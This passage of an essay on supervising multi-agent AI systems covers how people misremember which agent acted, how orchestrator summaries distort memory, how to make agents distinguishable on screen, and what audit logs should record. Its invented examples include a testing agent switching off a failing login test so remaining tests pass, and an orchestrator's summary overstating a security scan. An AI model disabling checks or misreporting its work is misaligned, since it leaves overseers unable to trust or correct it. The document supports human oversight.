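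The mistake is hard to notice because she accurately remembers doing careful work. She did think about how long to keep the addresses and who should see them, but she never considered whether the log needed them at all, because Planner had already put them in. The auditor now believes that a person considered that question and decided the log needed them.

The experiments suggest that this is more likely than the earlier version of the example, in which she only skimmed Planner's message. People rarely claimed ideas that they had only heard again. But ignoring an idea carries a different risk, which is repeating it later as if it were new. In Perfect and Stark's first experiment, participants who tried to think of new ideas repeated an average of 1.23 old ideas that they had done nothing with, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 from each group of ideas they had imagined or improved. The second experiment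 found no such difference, so the evidence is mixed. If the first result carries over to supervising agents, a supervisor who skims past the email addresses in Planner's message may suggest a week later that they be stored, thinking the idea is her own. She may then find them in Planner's plan and take this as a sign that Planner independently agrees with her.

*The AI Memory Gap* recommends that people who have to rely on memory do both steps themselves or leave both to the AI, because this helps them remember sources. This advice suits a supervisor poorly, because if she stopped editing plans in order to remember whose they were, she would lose many of her chances to correct them. Trying harder to remember afterwards may not be enough. Instructions to check sources carefully reduced errors when people were producing new ideas, but a cash reward didn't stop people from claiming others' ideas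 as their own after improving them. It is safer to record who proposed each step while the work is going on.

### The instruction she disowns

In the earlier example of the broken checkout page, the supervisor told Deployer to skip the trial run but never went back to that line, so she only weakly remembers writing it. Deployer then reported in its own words that it had skipped the trial run. When AI had put their own ideas into words, as Deployer did here, Zindulka's participants credited AI with about a third of those ideas.

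The wording of the engineer's question may make the error more likely. If he asks what Deployer decided before the release, the supervisor is in the same position as the people who tried to recall their partner's answers. Her own instruction may come to mind first, and she may list it as one of Deployer's decisions. If he asks what she told Deployer to do, the same memory gives the right answer. Nobody has tested this with agents, but asking both questions takes little time.

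A supervisor may also tend to attribute decisions to the agents because they do most of the work. Hollins and colleagues note that in the group experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, people credited more of their own ideas to others when they had contributed a smaller share of the total. If a supervisor makes one decision for every fifty that the agents make, she will usually be right to guess that an agent made a given decision, but she will be wrong whenever the decision was her own.

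None of these experiments involved blame. The supervisor has a reason to remember the decision as Deployer's if the release broke the checkout page, and as her own if it succeeded. In studies of joint work such as housework, people tend to claim more than their share, but those studies don't show how people would remember a failure.

The experiments also didn't test approvals, which are probably a supervisor's most common contribution. If she clicks "approve" on Deployer's request without changing anything, she has done little of the mental work that leads people to claim an idea. She may instead forget the request. Zindulka's participants recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone, but only 88% of those for which the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. A supervisor who has forgotten her approval could honestly tell the engineer that Deployer acted without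 permission. But if she had spent an hour on the fault before Deployer proposed the fix she approved, she might remember the fix as her own.

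## How later summaries and reports change what a supervisor remembers

Reading something after an event can also change a supervisor's memory of it. In what psychologists call the misinformation effect, people report an event differently after receiving misleading information about it. The information can be misleading without anyone intending it, as when Planner mixes up two agents in its evening summary.

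The effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person does worse than about 77% of people who received no misinformation. But results vary so much between studies that the effect may be several related phenomena.

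### The stop sign and the yield sign

In experiments on the effect, people witness an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test. The best-known example is *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978), in which 195 students saw slides of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun at the stop sign (or, for half of them, the yield sign). This question named the wrong sign for 100 students.

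Twenty minutes later, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. 75% chose correctly when the question had named the right sign, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Misleading questions also did more harm when students read them later. In a larger experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied the delay before the test up to a week. Students who read the misleading question straight after the slides chose correctly 46% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those who read it just before the test. By two days, students who had read nothing about the sign were only guessing, so little memory remained to check a late suggestion against. This would make a summary that a supervisor reads days after the event more likely to distort her memory than one she reads that evening. However, a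 1977 experiment with different material had found the opposite, and neither research team could explain why.

The last experiment in the series is the closest match to an orchestrator's summary. Eighty people saw slides of another accident, then read a three-paragraph description supposedly written by someone who had spent much more time looking at the slides. The description got some details wrong, such as putting a shovel against a tree where the slide showed a pair of skis. People later picked the right slide 55.3% of the time for those details and 70.8% of the time for details the description had not changed. Planner has a similar advantage over the supervisor, because she knows that it received every agent's messages and that she skimmed only a few.

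### Do people lose the original memory?

Loftus and colleagues thought that the later information either altered the original memory or created a stronger one that suppressed it, but they couldn't tell from their data which had happened. In 1985, the psychologists McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that these experiments didn't show any change in memory.

Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 40% of people remember the original detail and the other 60% never noticed it or have forgotten it. Without misinformation, those 60% guess, and half of them guess right, so 70% of all answers are correct. Suppose a misleading description then reaches everyone. The 40% who remember still answer correctly. Of the other 60%, half recall the description and choose its wrong detail, while the other half guess as before. Accuracy falls from 70% to $0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, or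 55%, almost exactly as in the experiment with the skis, although nobody's memory of the original has changed.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the misleading answer from the test. Someone who saw a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the misinformation had erased the memory of the hammer, misled people should have done worse than people who weren't misled, but they did about as well. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) reports that later studies with this stricter test, when combined, show a small but reliable effect. So misinformation probably damages the original memory somewhat, but much less than the standard test suggests.

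People may also remember correctly but go along with what the experimenter seems to want. To check for this, Loftus and colleagues told 90 students the purpose of the study after the test, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two got both answers right.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated the timing experiment online, using a car accident staged in a video game and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. The effect appeared again. It was smaller when people had four answers to choose from and bet points on their confidence, so compliance seems to explain part of it. The effect vanished when people received the misleading version before the original event. This favours the view that later information blocks or overwrites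 an earlier memory, though the researchers caution that changing the order might have had other consequences.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the supervisor never noticed which agent acted, she has to look it up, because trying harder to remember won't help. A warning might be enough if she did notice but trusts Planner's version over her own.

### Asking where a detail came from

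Another possibility is that the supervisor remembers both the event and the summary but mistakes a detail from the summary for something she saw. Under the source monitoring framework, this is an ordinary source error.

In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson tested this idea by changing only the final question. People saw a picture and then read a text that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. When asked "yes" or "no" whether each item had been in the picture, people showed the usual effect of mistaking items from the text for items in the picture. The effect disappeared among people who were asked where they had met each item. People can answer a yes-or-no question from familiarity, but a list of possible sources reminds them that an item may feel familiar because of the text.

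*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older adults, an age group with poorer source memory on average. Participants described a picture in writing, read either an accurate or a misleading text about it, and described the picture again before taking a surprise test. The misleading text increased errors on the yes-or-no version of the test but not on the source version.

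Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the text immediately after seeing the picture, which is easier than most real situations. *And that's the way it was?*, a 1993 master's thesis, repeated their experiment with a week's delay. It predicted that even the source question would now fail, but the question still prevented the effect.

But the source question doesn't always work. Blank and Launay cite several experiments in which people taking source tests often claimed to have seen details that someone had only suggested to them. In a 1990 experiment, Lindsay told participants that the story they had read contained no correct answers to the test. Anyone who still gave an answer from the story presumably believed that it came from the event. Other researchers have found both poorer memory for the original details and confusion about sources in the same experiment, so one explanation doesn't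 rule out the other.

A source question can show a supervisor that she only read about an action, but not which agent took it.

### Chatbots and AI-edited images

AI can supply the misleading information too. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. One of four randomly assigned groups went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. For example, one was about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot.

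One group filled in an online form, and another answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot that used a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were right, added that the footage might show the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

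Everyone took the memory test immediately and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

| Group | Immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

In the first test, the agreeable chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. The difference from the group asked no questions was about 1.2 standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. People who used the chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the group asked no questions, but not more confident in their true ones.

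The chatbot's effect persisted for a week, as Chan and colleagues stress, but the gap with the other groups narrowed. The gap between the agreeable-chatbot group and the group asked no questions shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The group asked no questions made nearly twice as many errors after the week, perhaps because people forgot more of the video or because the first test introduced them to the false details.

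The comparison between the two chatbots is the most useful one for supervisors. Both asked the same misleading questions, so the extra 9.6 points came from the agreement and elaboration. If a supervisor types, "Coder switched off the login test, didn't it?" and Planner agrees and adds a plausible reason, she now has a detailed confirmation of what was only a guess. But the researchers instructed Chan's chatbot to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would do so.

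Images can have a similar effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the same MIT laboratory in which people looked at photographs and later saw AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos based on them. Many then remembered the edited version, such as a smiling woman who hadn't smiled in the original. The review gives no figures for this experiment. It also concludes that deepfakes, which are convincing fabricated videos, can create false memories but may be no better at it than a convincing written account, so a summary isn't necessarily safer because it is plain text.

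### When the orchestrator names the wrong agent

In most of these experiments the misinformation changes an object, such as a road sign, whereas a supervisor's problem is a changed name. The closest evidence is a 2013 study, covered in the same review, of military personnel who went through a stressful 30-minute interrogation during training. Some later received misinformation about who had interrogated them and came to identify a different person. If people can misremember someone who questioned them aggressively for half an hour, a supervisor could also misremember which agent sent a two-line message. But extreme stress impairs memory, so they may have been easier to mislead than someone at a desk.

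Accurate summaries also help memory. In the experiment with 90 students, split into three groups of 30, 19 students chose the correct sign when their questionnaire mentioned no sign, 21 when it named the right one, and 13 when it named the wrong one. Naming the right sign therefore added two correct answers, while naming the wrong one removed six. On those figures, a summary would improve a supervisor's memory on average if it named the right agent more than three quarters of the time. The groups are far too small to establish the exact threshold, but a reasonably accurate summary probably increases the number of actions she remembers correctly.

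However, everyone who reads a summary gets the same errors, a problem that averages don't show. Without the summary, two people who misremember which agent took an action may well name different agents, and the disagreement would prompt them to check. If both have read a summary that wrongly names Coder, they agree, and each takes the other's agreement as confirmation.

A summary can introduce errors about who said what even when the original messages are correct. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory systems that AI agents use to store and look up past conversations. The test used long, generated workplace chats between simulated colleagues, with questions whose answers could depend on who was asking or who had spoken. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, and no system scored above 27.1% on questions about decisions that had changed during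 the discussion.

Most of these systems shorten messages to brief facts before storing them. They were designed for one user, so they treat a person's identity as a label on a separate store of facts and not as part of what each fact means. If two people make conflicting statements, the newer one may replace the older. Yang and colleagues traced most wrong answers to a failure to find the relevant message, and concluded that speaker information was already lost when the system stored the conversation.

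The 46% is not an estimate of how often a summary names the wrong speaker, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure that separately and kept only questions that a competent search system had already failed. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to store the conversations, so current systems may do better. Their more useful finding is how the names get lost.

In the invented case, Planner might store Tester's message as "login test switched off" and Coder's as "payment tests edited", without recording which agent sent each one. When Planner writes the summary that evening, it may fill in Coder's name because Coder usually edits files. The summary would then be least reliable about actions outside an agent's usual role, and the supervisor's own expectations mislead her about those same actions. This is an inference, because Yang's speakers were people with job titles, not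 agents with tools.

### Warning people about the summary

Warnings substantially reduce the effect of misinformation, even when they come after it. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before the memory test that what they had read was, or might be, wrong. They measured the effect of misinformation as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without misinformation. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Warnings reduced the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original details, and from 4.84 to 2.10 for acceptance of the false ones.

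Suppose people without misinformation get 80% right. An odds ratio of 3.40 then means misled people get about 54% right, and one of 1.47 means they get about 73%, so the warning recovers most of the loss. The warning also barely reduced accuracy on details that nobody had misdescribed, so people didn't just start doubting everything.

The kind of warning may matter. Those that explained why the misinformation was there worked best, but only three papers tested this. Warnings worked less well against false details when people had to recall an answer than when they recognised it among options, and a supervisor usually has to recall. Loftus and colleagues add in their review that warnings about a specific item work much better than general ones, and that warnings given in advance tend to wear off after long delays.

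A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is probably the weakest kind of warning, because it is general and given in advance. A better warning would appear when the supervisor is about to act on an attribution, and would explain that Planner fills in names from stored notes and sometimes picks the agent that usually does that kind of work. Anyone who knows that a line in the summary is wrong should correct the summary itself before it reaches the weekly report. In one experiment in the review, people who encountered a false detail three times accepted it more often than people who encountered it once.

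She also can't count on noticing the bad lines herself. In 1979 Loftus found that people rejected blatantly false information and also became more resistant to subtler errors. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, and neither result replicated, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*. Catching Planner in one obvious mistake may do little to protect a supervisor from its other mistakes.

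### Writing an account first, and linking back

It is unclear how writing down what happened before reading anyone else's version affects memory, though the practice seems sensible. In the 1978 timing experiment, students who answered questions soon after the slides remembered the sign somewhat better a day later, even if no question had mentioned it, but the difference was not reliable over all the delays. But later researchers found that recalling an event first can make people more open to misinformation about it, an effect they call retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. The fifty-year meta-analysis found no significant effect of early testing in either direction.

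The better reason for writing a note is that the note doesn't change. If the supervisor types "Tester switched off login test" at 10:45, the note will still name Tester after she has read three summaries that name Coder. The note only has to name the agent and be older than the summary. She can't write notes on a hundred actions a day, so she might write them only for actions that surprise her or would be hard to undo.

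Someone still has to compare the note with the summary, and AI may not do this well. *Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories* (Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-sample pilot in which a language model compared a person's description of a comic strip with an AI's. In one sample, the person wrote that two spies walked to a table shoulder to shoulder, while the AI wrote that they wrestled each other there. The model treated these as compatible, but both human judges saw a conflict. The judges often disagreed on other items, so the task is partly a matter of opinion. A conflict should be easier to spot when the note and the summary name different agents for the same action.

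If each line of the summary linked to the agent's original message or action in the log, she could also check an attribution without relying on memory. GroupMemBench gives some indirect support for this. A plain keyword search over the raw messages, with no AI processing, answered 43.2% of the questions, more than four of the five agent memory systems did. The original messages evidently contained information that the processed notes had lost.

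But links only help if people open them. Some experiments have found a misinformation effect even when participants could replay the original video, cued to the right moment. A supervisor who feels sure that Coder did it has no reason to click. It would be safer to make her open the original before she changes an agent's permissions. The summary could also show the agent's name from the log next to the relevant line, so that she sees any mismatch without looking for it. Linking to another summary would not help, since that summary may contain the same error.

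### The missing invoices

Suppose that at 15:02 on Wednesday, Tester deletes a folder of old test data and posts a message about it. The supervisor reads the message and sees no problem. The folder also held sample invoices that the sales team uses in demonstrations. Tester keeps deleted files in its own workspace until Friday night. On Wednesday evening, Planner writes in its summary that Coder cleared out the old test data.

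On Friday morning, a salesman asks who deleted the invoices. The supervisor remembers a message about the folder and associates it with Coder, so she tells him she saw Coder do it. Coder has no copy of the files, so she concludes they are gone and stops Coder from deleting anything. Tester empties its workspace that night.

Suppose she had changed a few habits beforehand. On Wednesday, because deletions are hard to undo, she types a one-line note: "15:05, Tester deleted old test data, didn't check what was in it". Each line of Planner's summary links to the original action, and at the top is a notice that Planner sometimes fills in names from stored notes.

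On Friday the salesman changes his question slightly and asks whether she saw Coder delete the folder or read about it. She thinks she did both, but she can picture only the line in the summary, so she checks. The summary names Coder, but her own note names Tester, and the link opens an entry that shows Tester deleting the folder at 15:02. She gets the invoices back from Tester's workspace before lunch and corrects the summary.

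Either the note or the link would have been enough to correct the mistake. The salesman's question didn't identify either agent, but without it she might not have opened the note or the link. If she had been at lunch when Tester deleted the folder, she would have had no note and no memory of the deletion to recover. She could still have answered that she had only read about it, and then followed the link.

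## Making agents easy to tell apart on the screen

The supervisor needed a note or a link to find out that Tester had deleted the invoices, because nothing about Tester's message had made its sender memorable. People remember sources better when the sources differ in ways they notice, so designers should give each agent some features of its own that the supervisor sees when she first reads its messages. How best to do this is still mostly guesswork. The closest experiment asked people what they thought of several displays, but didn't test what they remembered afterwards.

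### One voice or several

The designer first has to decide whether the supervisor deals with all four agents or only with Planner.

A single voice is easier to use than a choice of several assistants. In *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), 19 people used four voice assistants, including Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, in two ways. In one version, people picked an assistant before each question. In the other, software sent the question to all four and played the answer closest in meaning to the question. The single voice averaged 86 on a usability scale from 0 to 100, compared with 56 for the version where people picked an assistant. People also judged 71% of the single voice's answers correct, compared with 57% when they chose the assistant.

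Part of this advantage arose because participants didn't know the assistants. Nobody had used Ford's assistant for drivers before, and one person found picking hard "because I don't know what each assistant is capable of". The single voice also had four attempts at every question, while people who picked an assistant had one. A supervisor who has worked with Coder and Tester for months knows which of them to ask. Her difficulty is finding out which agent did something she never asked for, and the experiment didn't test that.

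Clarke and colleagues also found a case where a single voice failed. Asked what "LKA" meant, Ford's assistant correctly described a lane-keeping feature, but the other three didn't understand. The software chose one of the failed replies, "Didn't get that", and made the same kind of mistake in six similar cases. Someone who heard only that reply would conclude that the system couldn't answer, even though one of its assistants had answered correctly.

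Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, argues for an orchestrator because directing agents personally takes more effort with every group of agents added. The proposed display shows the user her goals and the progress towards each, and flags goals that are incomplete or in conflict. She has to open a panel to see which agent does what. Zhou had not yet tested the design on users.

This arrangement can miss problems that don't show up as unmet goals. Suppose the goal is that all active tests pass. If Tester switches off the login test, the remaining tests pass and the display marks the goal as achieved. The supervisor then has no reason to open the panel, so she doesn't learn that a test was switched off or which agent did it.

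Showing several agents may burden users less than expected. Chaves and Gerosa (2018), in *Single or multiple conversational agents?*, had people discuss a trip with either one chatbot or several, all secretly operated by humans. The conversations did not differ significantly in structure, but people reported more confusion with several chatbots and adopted strategies for taking turns.

Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018), in *Different but Equal*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the interface. In one version, four chatbots gave financial advice in the same chat, one as a general adviser and three as experts on particular investments. In the other, a single adviser seemed to write all the messages. People achieved their goals equally well with both. There was some evidence that people could predict the chatbots' behaviour better when they saw a team, and working with the team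 didn't seem to take more coordination.

An orchestrator coordinates the other agents and speaks for them, but a designer can have it coordinate while each agent speaks for itself. In Pinhanez's team version, the general adviser passed questions to the experts and summed up their answers, but each expert replied under its own name. Planner could likewise keep dividing up the work and writing summaries while each report appears under the name of the agent that did the work. It can still hide most of the detail, such as the 14 steps Coder took to fix a bug, but hiding the agent's name saves only one word. A single voice is still better for someone who only wants an answer and won't have to correct whatever produced it.

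### Names

Air traffic controllers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They direct many aircraft at once and identify each by its call sign, usually an airline's name or code followed by up to four characters. For the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Call Sign Confusion Evaluation Safety Study* (2000), British regulators and airlines analysed 482 reports of actual or potential confusion in 1997. In 217 of them (45%), someone actually confused two aircraft, including the controller in 99 of those cases. Controllers and crews had extra work in 73% of all the reports, and in three cases aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

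The details of these reports are useful for naming agents. In 66% of the reports, the similar call signs belonged to the same airline, so they began the same way. In 41%, they ended in the same two digits. Another 59 reports involved the same characters in a different order, such as 371 and 317. Call signs made up only of numbers accounted for 84% of the reports, but most British airlines used only numeric call signs at the time, so this doesn't show that letters are safer.

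In a later European study, similar call signs also contributed to 33% of 535 communication incidents between October 2004 and March 2005, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Close Calls* (2006). The next most common factor contributed to 12%.

British guidance tells airlines to avoid similar call sign numbers within their own fleet, use no more than three digits where possible, and avoid repeating digits. Airlines can also mix in letters. ICAO's *Use of Alphanumeric Callsigns to Reduce Callsign Confusion*, a paper for the UN's aviation agency, gives the example of an Emirates flight that changed from UAE408 to UAE58E. The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* tells American controllers to stress the parts of similar call signs that differ and to warn each pilot concerned. The FAA also lets them shorten some call signs once they are in contact, but never ones that sound alike.

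Names like "coder-1", "coder-2" and "coder-12" go against most of this advice. "Coder" and "Tester" are better because they start differently and describe the agents' roles. If the supervisor adds a second testing agent, "Login Tester" and "Payments Tester" would be easier to tell apart than "Tester 1" and "Tester 2", as long as the screen doesn't shorten both names to "Tester".

Role names have drawbacks, though. They encourage the supervisor to guess a message's source from the agents' roles, and they go out of date. If Tester starts writing code, keeping its name misleads her, but changing it makes earlier messages seem to come from an agent that no longer exists.

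Aviation offers better evidence for the problem than for the solution. In a paper submitted to ICAO, the United Arab Emirates reports that call signs with letters have reduced conflicts within airlines. Conflicts between airlines remain, because airlines don't coordinate their choices. A supervisor who uses agents from two companies could have the same trouble if both companies name an agent "Reviewer", so she needs to be able to rename them.

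EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, offers airlines software that finds similar call signs in their schedules. Its *EVAIR Bulletin No 25* shows slightly more reports of similar call signs from 2018 to 2022 among airlines that used the software than among those that didn't. This doesn't prove that the software fails, because more airlines were adopting it and the organisations that send in reports have never agreed on what counts as similar. The bulletin also mentions call signs ending in a 5 that looked like an S on pilots' screens, so a name that is distinct when spoken can still be ambiguous when read.

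### Avatars

People can easily overlook a name in small type, so designers often add a picture. In *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a picture can convey an agent's job. They designed ten grey, faceless figures with coloured props, such as a light bulb in a thought bubble for an agent that produces ideas. They then analysed 91 people's ratings of how well each figure suited each of ten jobs. Six figures clearly conveyed the intended job, but the other four were ambiguous. For example, people rated the figure meant for summarising documents as slightly better suited to improving them.

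The researchers then built a working system with five agents. They randomly assigned people to one of four versions, had them complete four office tasks, and analysed results from 121 of them. They also interviewed five users of each version.

| Version | What people saw | What they said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | A note above the answer naming the agents used | Most thought they were dealing with one agent |
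| Detailed text | A longer note that also explained what each agent was for | Some noticed several agents, while others ignored the note or confused it with the answer |
| Merged avatar | One picture combining the agents' props, beside one answer | Mostly decoration |
| Separate avatars | Each agent's contribution, with its own picture | The clearest sense of different agents, and a quick way to find the relevant part |

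The questionnaires showed no significant differences among the four versions in satisfaction with the explanations, change in trust or workload. But with about 30 people per version, a comparison of two versions would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The avatars could therefore have had a moderate effect, good or bad, that the study was too small to detect.

The interviews support using separate avatars, but they can't show that the pictures themselves helped, because that version also split the answer into separate contributions while the others presented a single answer. No one was shown separate contributions labelled only with plain names. Since people mostly ignored the merged avatar, I think the splitting helped more than the pictures.

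Rapp and colleagues didn't test whether people remembered which agent had contributed what. Someone might like the avatars, use them to find an answer, and still name the wrong agent the next day. The participants were paid online workers with no responsibility for the agents afterwards, so they had less reason than a supervisor to notice which agent had done the work.

Separate avatars can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. One participant trusted the system more because "all the angles" checked out, but all five agents ran on the same language model and could easily have made the same mistake. Rapp and colleagues cite an experiment by Song's group in which several agreeing agents changed people's opinions more than a single agent did. A supervisor who sees Coder, Tester and Deployer each approve a release may think three reviewers have checked it, even though one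 model has mostly repeated its own judgement.

Rapp and colleagues expect distinct avatars to become harder to design as the number of agents grows. Designing four is manageable, but with 20 agents the supervisor would probably have to rely on names again.

### Colour, voice and position

Colour is easy to add, but the shirt experiment described earlier suggests that it may not help unless it stands for something the supervisor uses, such as an agent's role or project. Only a few colours are easy to tell apart, and they can conflict with meanings the program already gives them. If red means an error elsewhere on the screen, an agent with a red label will look broken.

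If the agents speak aloud, different voices are an obvious choice. In text, the nearest equivalent is a different writing style for each agent. One of Rapp's participants had read the detailed notes about the agents and still felt there was only one, because the tone was always about the same. A designer could tell Tester to write in short, blunt sentences and Coder to explain more. But I wouldn't rely on style for anything important, because those instructions could also affect the agents' work, and any difference in style disappears when Planner rewrites the messages.

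If each agent keeps a fixed position on the screen, the supervisor can learn where to find it. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) used a layout that could also suit agents. People supervised three or six simulated robots on a map, with a list of the robots at the side. In some conditions the list also displayed warnings, and people were more likely to fixate on problems flagged there. A warning beside Tester's name could therefore draw the supervisor's eyes to the right agent, though she might then watch agents without warnings less closely.

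Supervisors can tell agents apart by their position on the screen only if the positions stay the same. Many chat programs move the latest conversation to the top of the list, which is convenient for replying but changes the agents' positions. A supervisor who is used to finding Coder at the top may click there and give Coder's instructions to Tester.

### One thread or several

If each agent has its own thread, the supervisor always knows who wrote the message in front of her, and Tester's report no longer appears next to Coder's request. But the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed still lost track of their separate windows. Separate threads also hide the order of events. If Coder changes the login page at 10:20 and the login test starts failing at 10:35, the supervisor may not connect the two until she opens both threads and compares the times.

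A shared thread shows that order but makes it less clear who is talking to whom. By default in Pinhanez's system, the chatbot that spoke last answered the person's next message. Suppose the four agents follow the same rule. Coder asks whether it may edit the payment tests. While the supervisor is still thinking about this, Tester posts that it would like to delete some old files. She types "yes, go ahead" in reply to Coder, and Tester deletes the files. The log shows that she approved the deletion, but she remembers approving the edit.

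Pinhanez's users could also address a chatbot directly by typing its name after an @ sign. If agents can change files, the program should probably reject any approval that doesn't specify an agent. Similarly, the international air traffic control procedures reprinted in the Civil Aviation Authority's study require controllers and pilots to include the aircraft's call sign whenever they give or read back a clearance.

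A compromise is to keep a shared thread and let the supervisor filter it by agent. She can then see the order of events across all agents or follow one agent's work. But she may forget that the filter is on and assume that the agents it hides are inactive.

### When messages leave the screen

Avatars, colours and positions usually disappear when somebody copies a message. If the supervisor pastes "Switched off the login test, continuing with the rest" into an email to a colleague, neither of them can tell from the email which agent wrote it. A screenshot keeps the avatar if she includes it, but her colleague may not know which agent a grey figure with a checklist stands for.

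The simplest solution is to put the agent's name in the sentence, as in "Tester switched off the login test". The name then stays with the sentence when someone copies it, and the supervisor comes across it whenever she reads the whole sentence. The program can add the name automatically from its own log, which is safer than trusting each agent to identify itself correctly. However, after a hundred such sentences in a day, she may stop noticing the names.

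Summaries need more care, because Planner can leave out an agent's name or get it wrong. If Planner merges "Coder edited the payment tests" and "Tester switched off the login test" into "The team updated the tests", the sentence is accurate, but the reader can't tell from it whose permissions to change. Planner should merge actions only when the same agent took them, and the program should fill in each name from the log. This would make the summary longer, perhaps by a few lines a day.

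### A new screen for the four agents

The old screen showed all four agents' messages in one column and one typeface. The new one keeps the shared column but changes what surrounds each message.

| Part of the screen | New design | Closest evidence | What nobody has tested, as far as a brief search shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Each agent's work appears separately under its own name | Interviews by Rapp and colleagues | Whether people remember the agent later |
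| Names | Planner, Coder, Tester and Deployer, never shortened or numbered | Call-sign reports | Whether the same rules reduce mistakes about agents |
| Pictures | One for each role, checked with users first | Ratings collected by Rapp and colleagues | Whether pictures add anything to names |
| List at the side | Four rows in a fixed order, with a mark for unusual actions | Bahodi and colleagues, on warnings | Whether the marks help people remember who acted |
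| Approvals | The button names the agent and the action | The rule for aircraft clearances | Whether people read the button |
| Summaries and copied text | The log supplies the agent's name in every sentence | Indirect, from research on misleading summaries | Whether readers notice the names |

On the morning of the switched-off login test, Coder's request now ends with a button labeled "Approve Coder's edit to the payment tests". At 10:40 a new line, "Tester switched off the login test", appears with Tester's picture beside it. A mark also appears in Tester's row at the side, because switching off a test is on a short list of actions that the supervisor wants to notice. She is still busy with Coder's request and spends only a few seconds on the new line, but she reads Tester's name as part of what happened and sees the mark in the third row, where Tester always is.

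She may still say "Coder" the next day. The new screen gives her more to remember Tester by, but it can't make her pay attention, and by the evening she will have read thirty more messages from Coder. The marks will also stop being useful if the list of unusual actions grows until every row is marked.

A company could evaluate the new screen with the memory test described earlier. Each supervisor would use the old screen for half a day and the new one for the other half, and half of the supervisors would start with the new one. One surprise test the next day would cover both screens. The company should also record how long supervisors took and how many problems they missed, since a screen that helps them remember Tester's name might still slow them down or distract them from what Tester did.

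## Keeping a record of which agent did what

The new screen can show Tester's name beside the login test only if the program behind it recorded that Tester acted. An audit trail is a lasting, time-ordered record of who did what, on whose authority and with what result. A good one lets the supervisor find the right agent even for an action she never saw, but if the record is poor, she may look up the switched-off test and learn only that someone using the company's build account changed a file.

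### What each entry should hold

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample entry for a task that one agent hands to another. The entry records both agents' identities, the task, the permissions, the time and the outcome, and links the task to the one that led to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction behind the action, the tool's inputs and outputs, and whether anyone approved the action. A supervisor also needs to know which instance of the agent acted, which model it used and which version of its instructions it had, because all three can change while the agent's name stays the same.

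In the invented case, a complete entry for the login test might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:40:07 | What else was happening? |
| Agent | Tester, permanent ID T-07 | Whose instructions or permissions may need to change? |
| Instance | T-07, run 212, started at 08:55 | Which run should she stop or isolate? |
| Model and version | The model's full name and release date | Did the behaviour start with a new model? |
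| Instructions | Tester's instructions, version 14 | What standing text was the agent working from? |
| Delegated by | Planner, for the supervisor's 09:05 request to update the payment page | On whose authority did it act? |
| Inputs | Planner's task message and a report that the login test had failed | What information did it have? |
| Tool call | Edit the login test file and mark the test "skip" | What exactly did it do? |
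| Result | File saved, previous version kept | Did it work, and can she undo it? |
| Approved by | Nobody; the supervisor gave Tester standing permission to edit test files on 12 January | Did a person consider this action? |
| Edited by | Nobody | Did a person change it before it took effect? |

The program that runs the tools should write these entries, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Planner's summary listed a full security scan, but Tester had scanned only two of the nine modules. Entries from the scanning tool would have shown only those two scans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises developers to log agents' reasoning, including the plans they rejected. Tester's logged reasoning could help explain why it switched off the test, but this is still Tester's own account, so the log should keep it separate from the program's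 entries.

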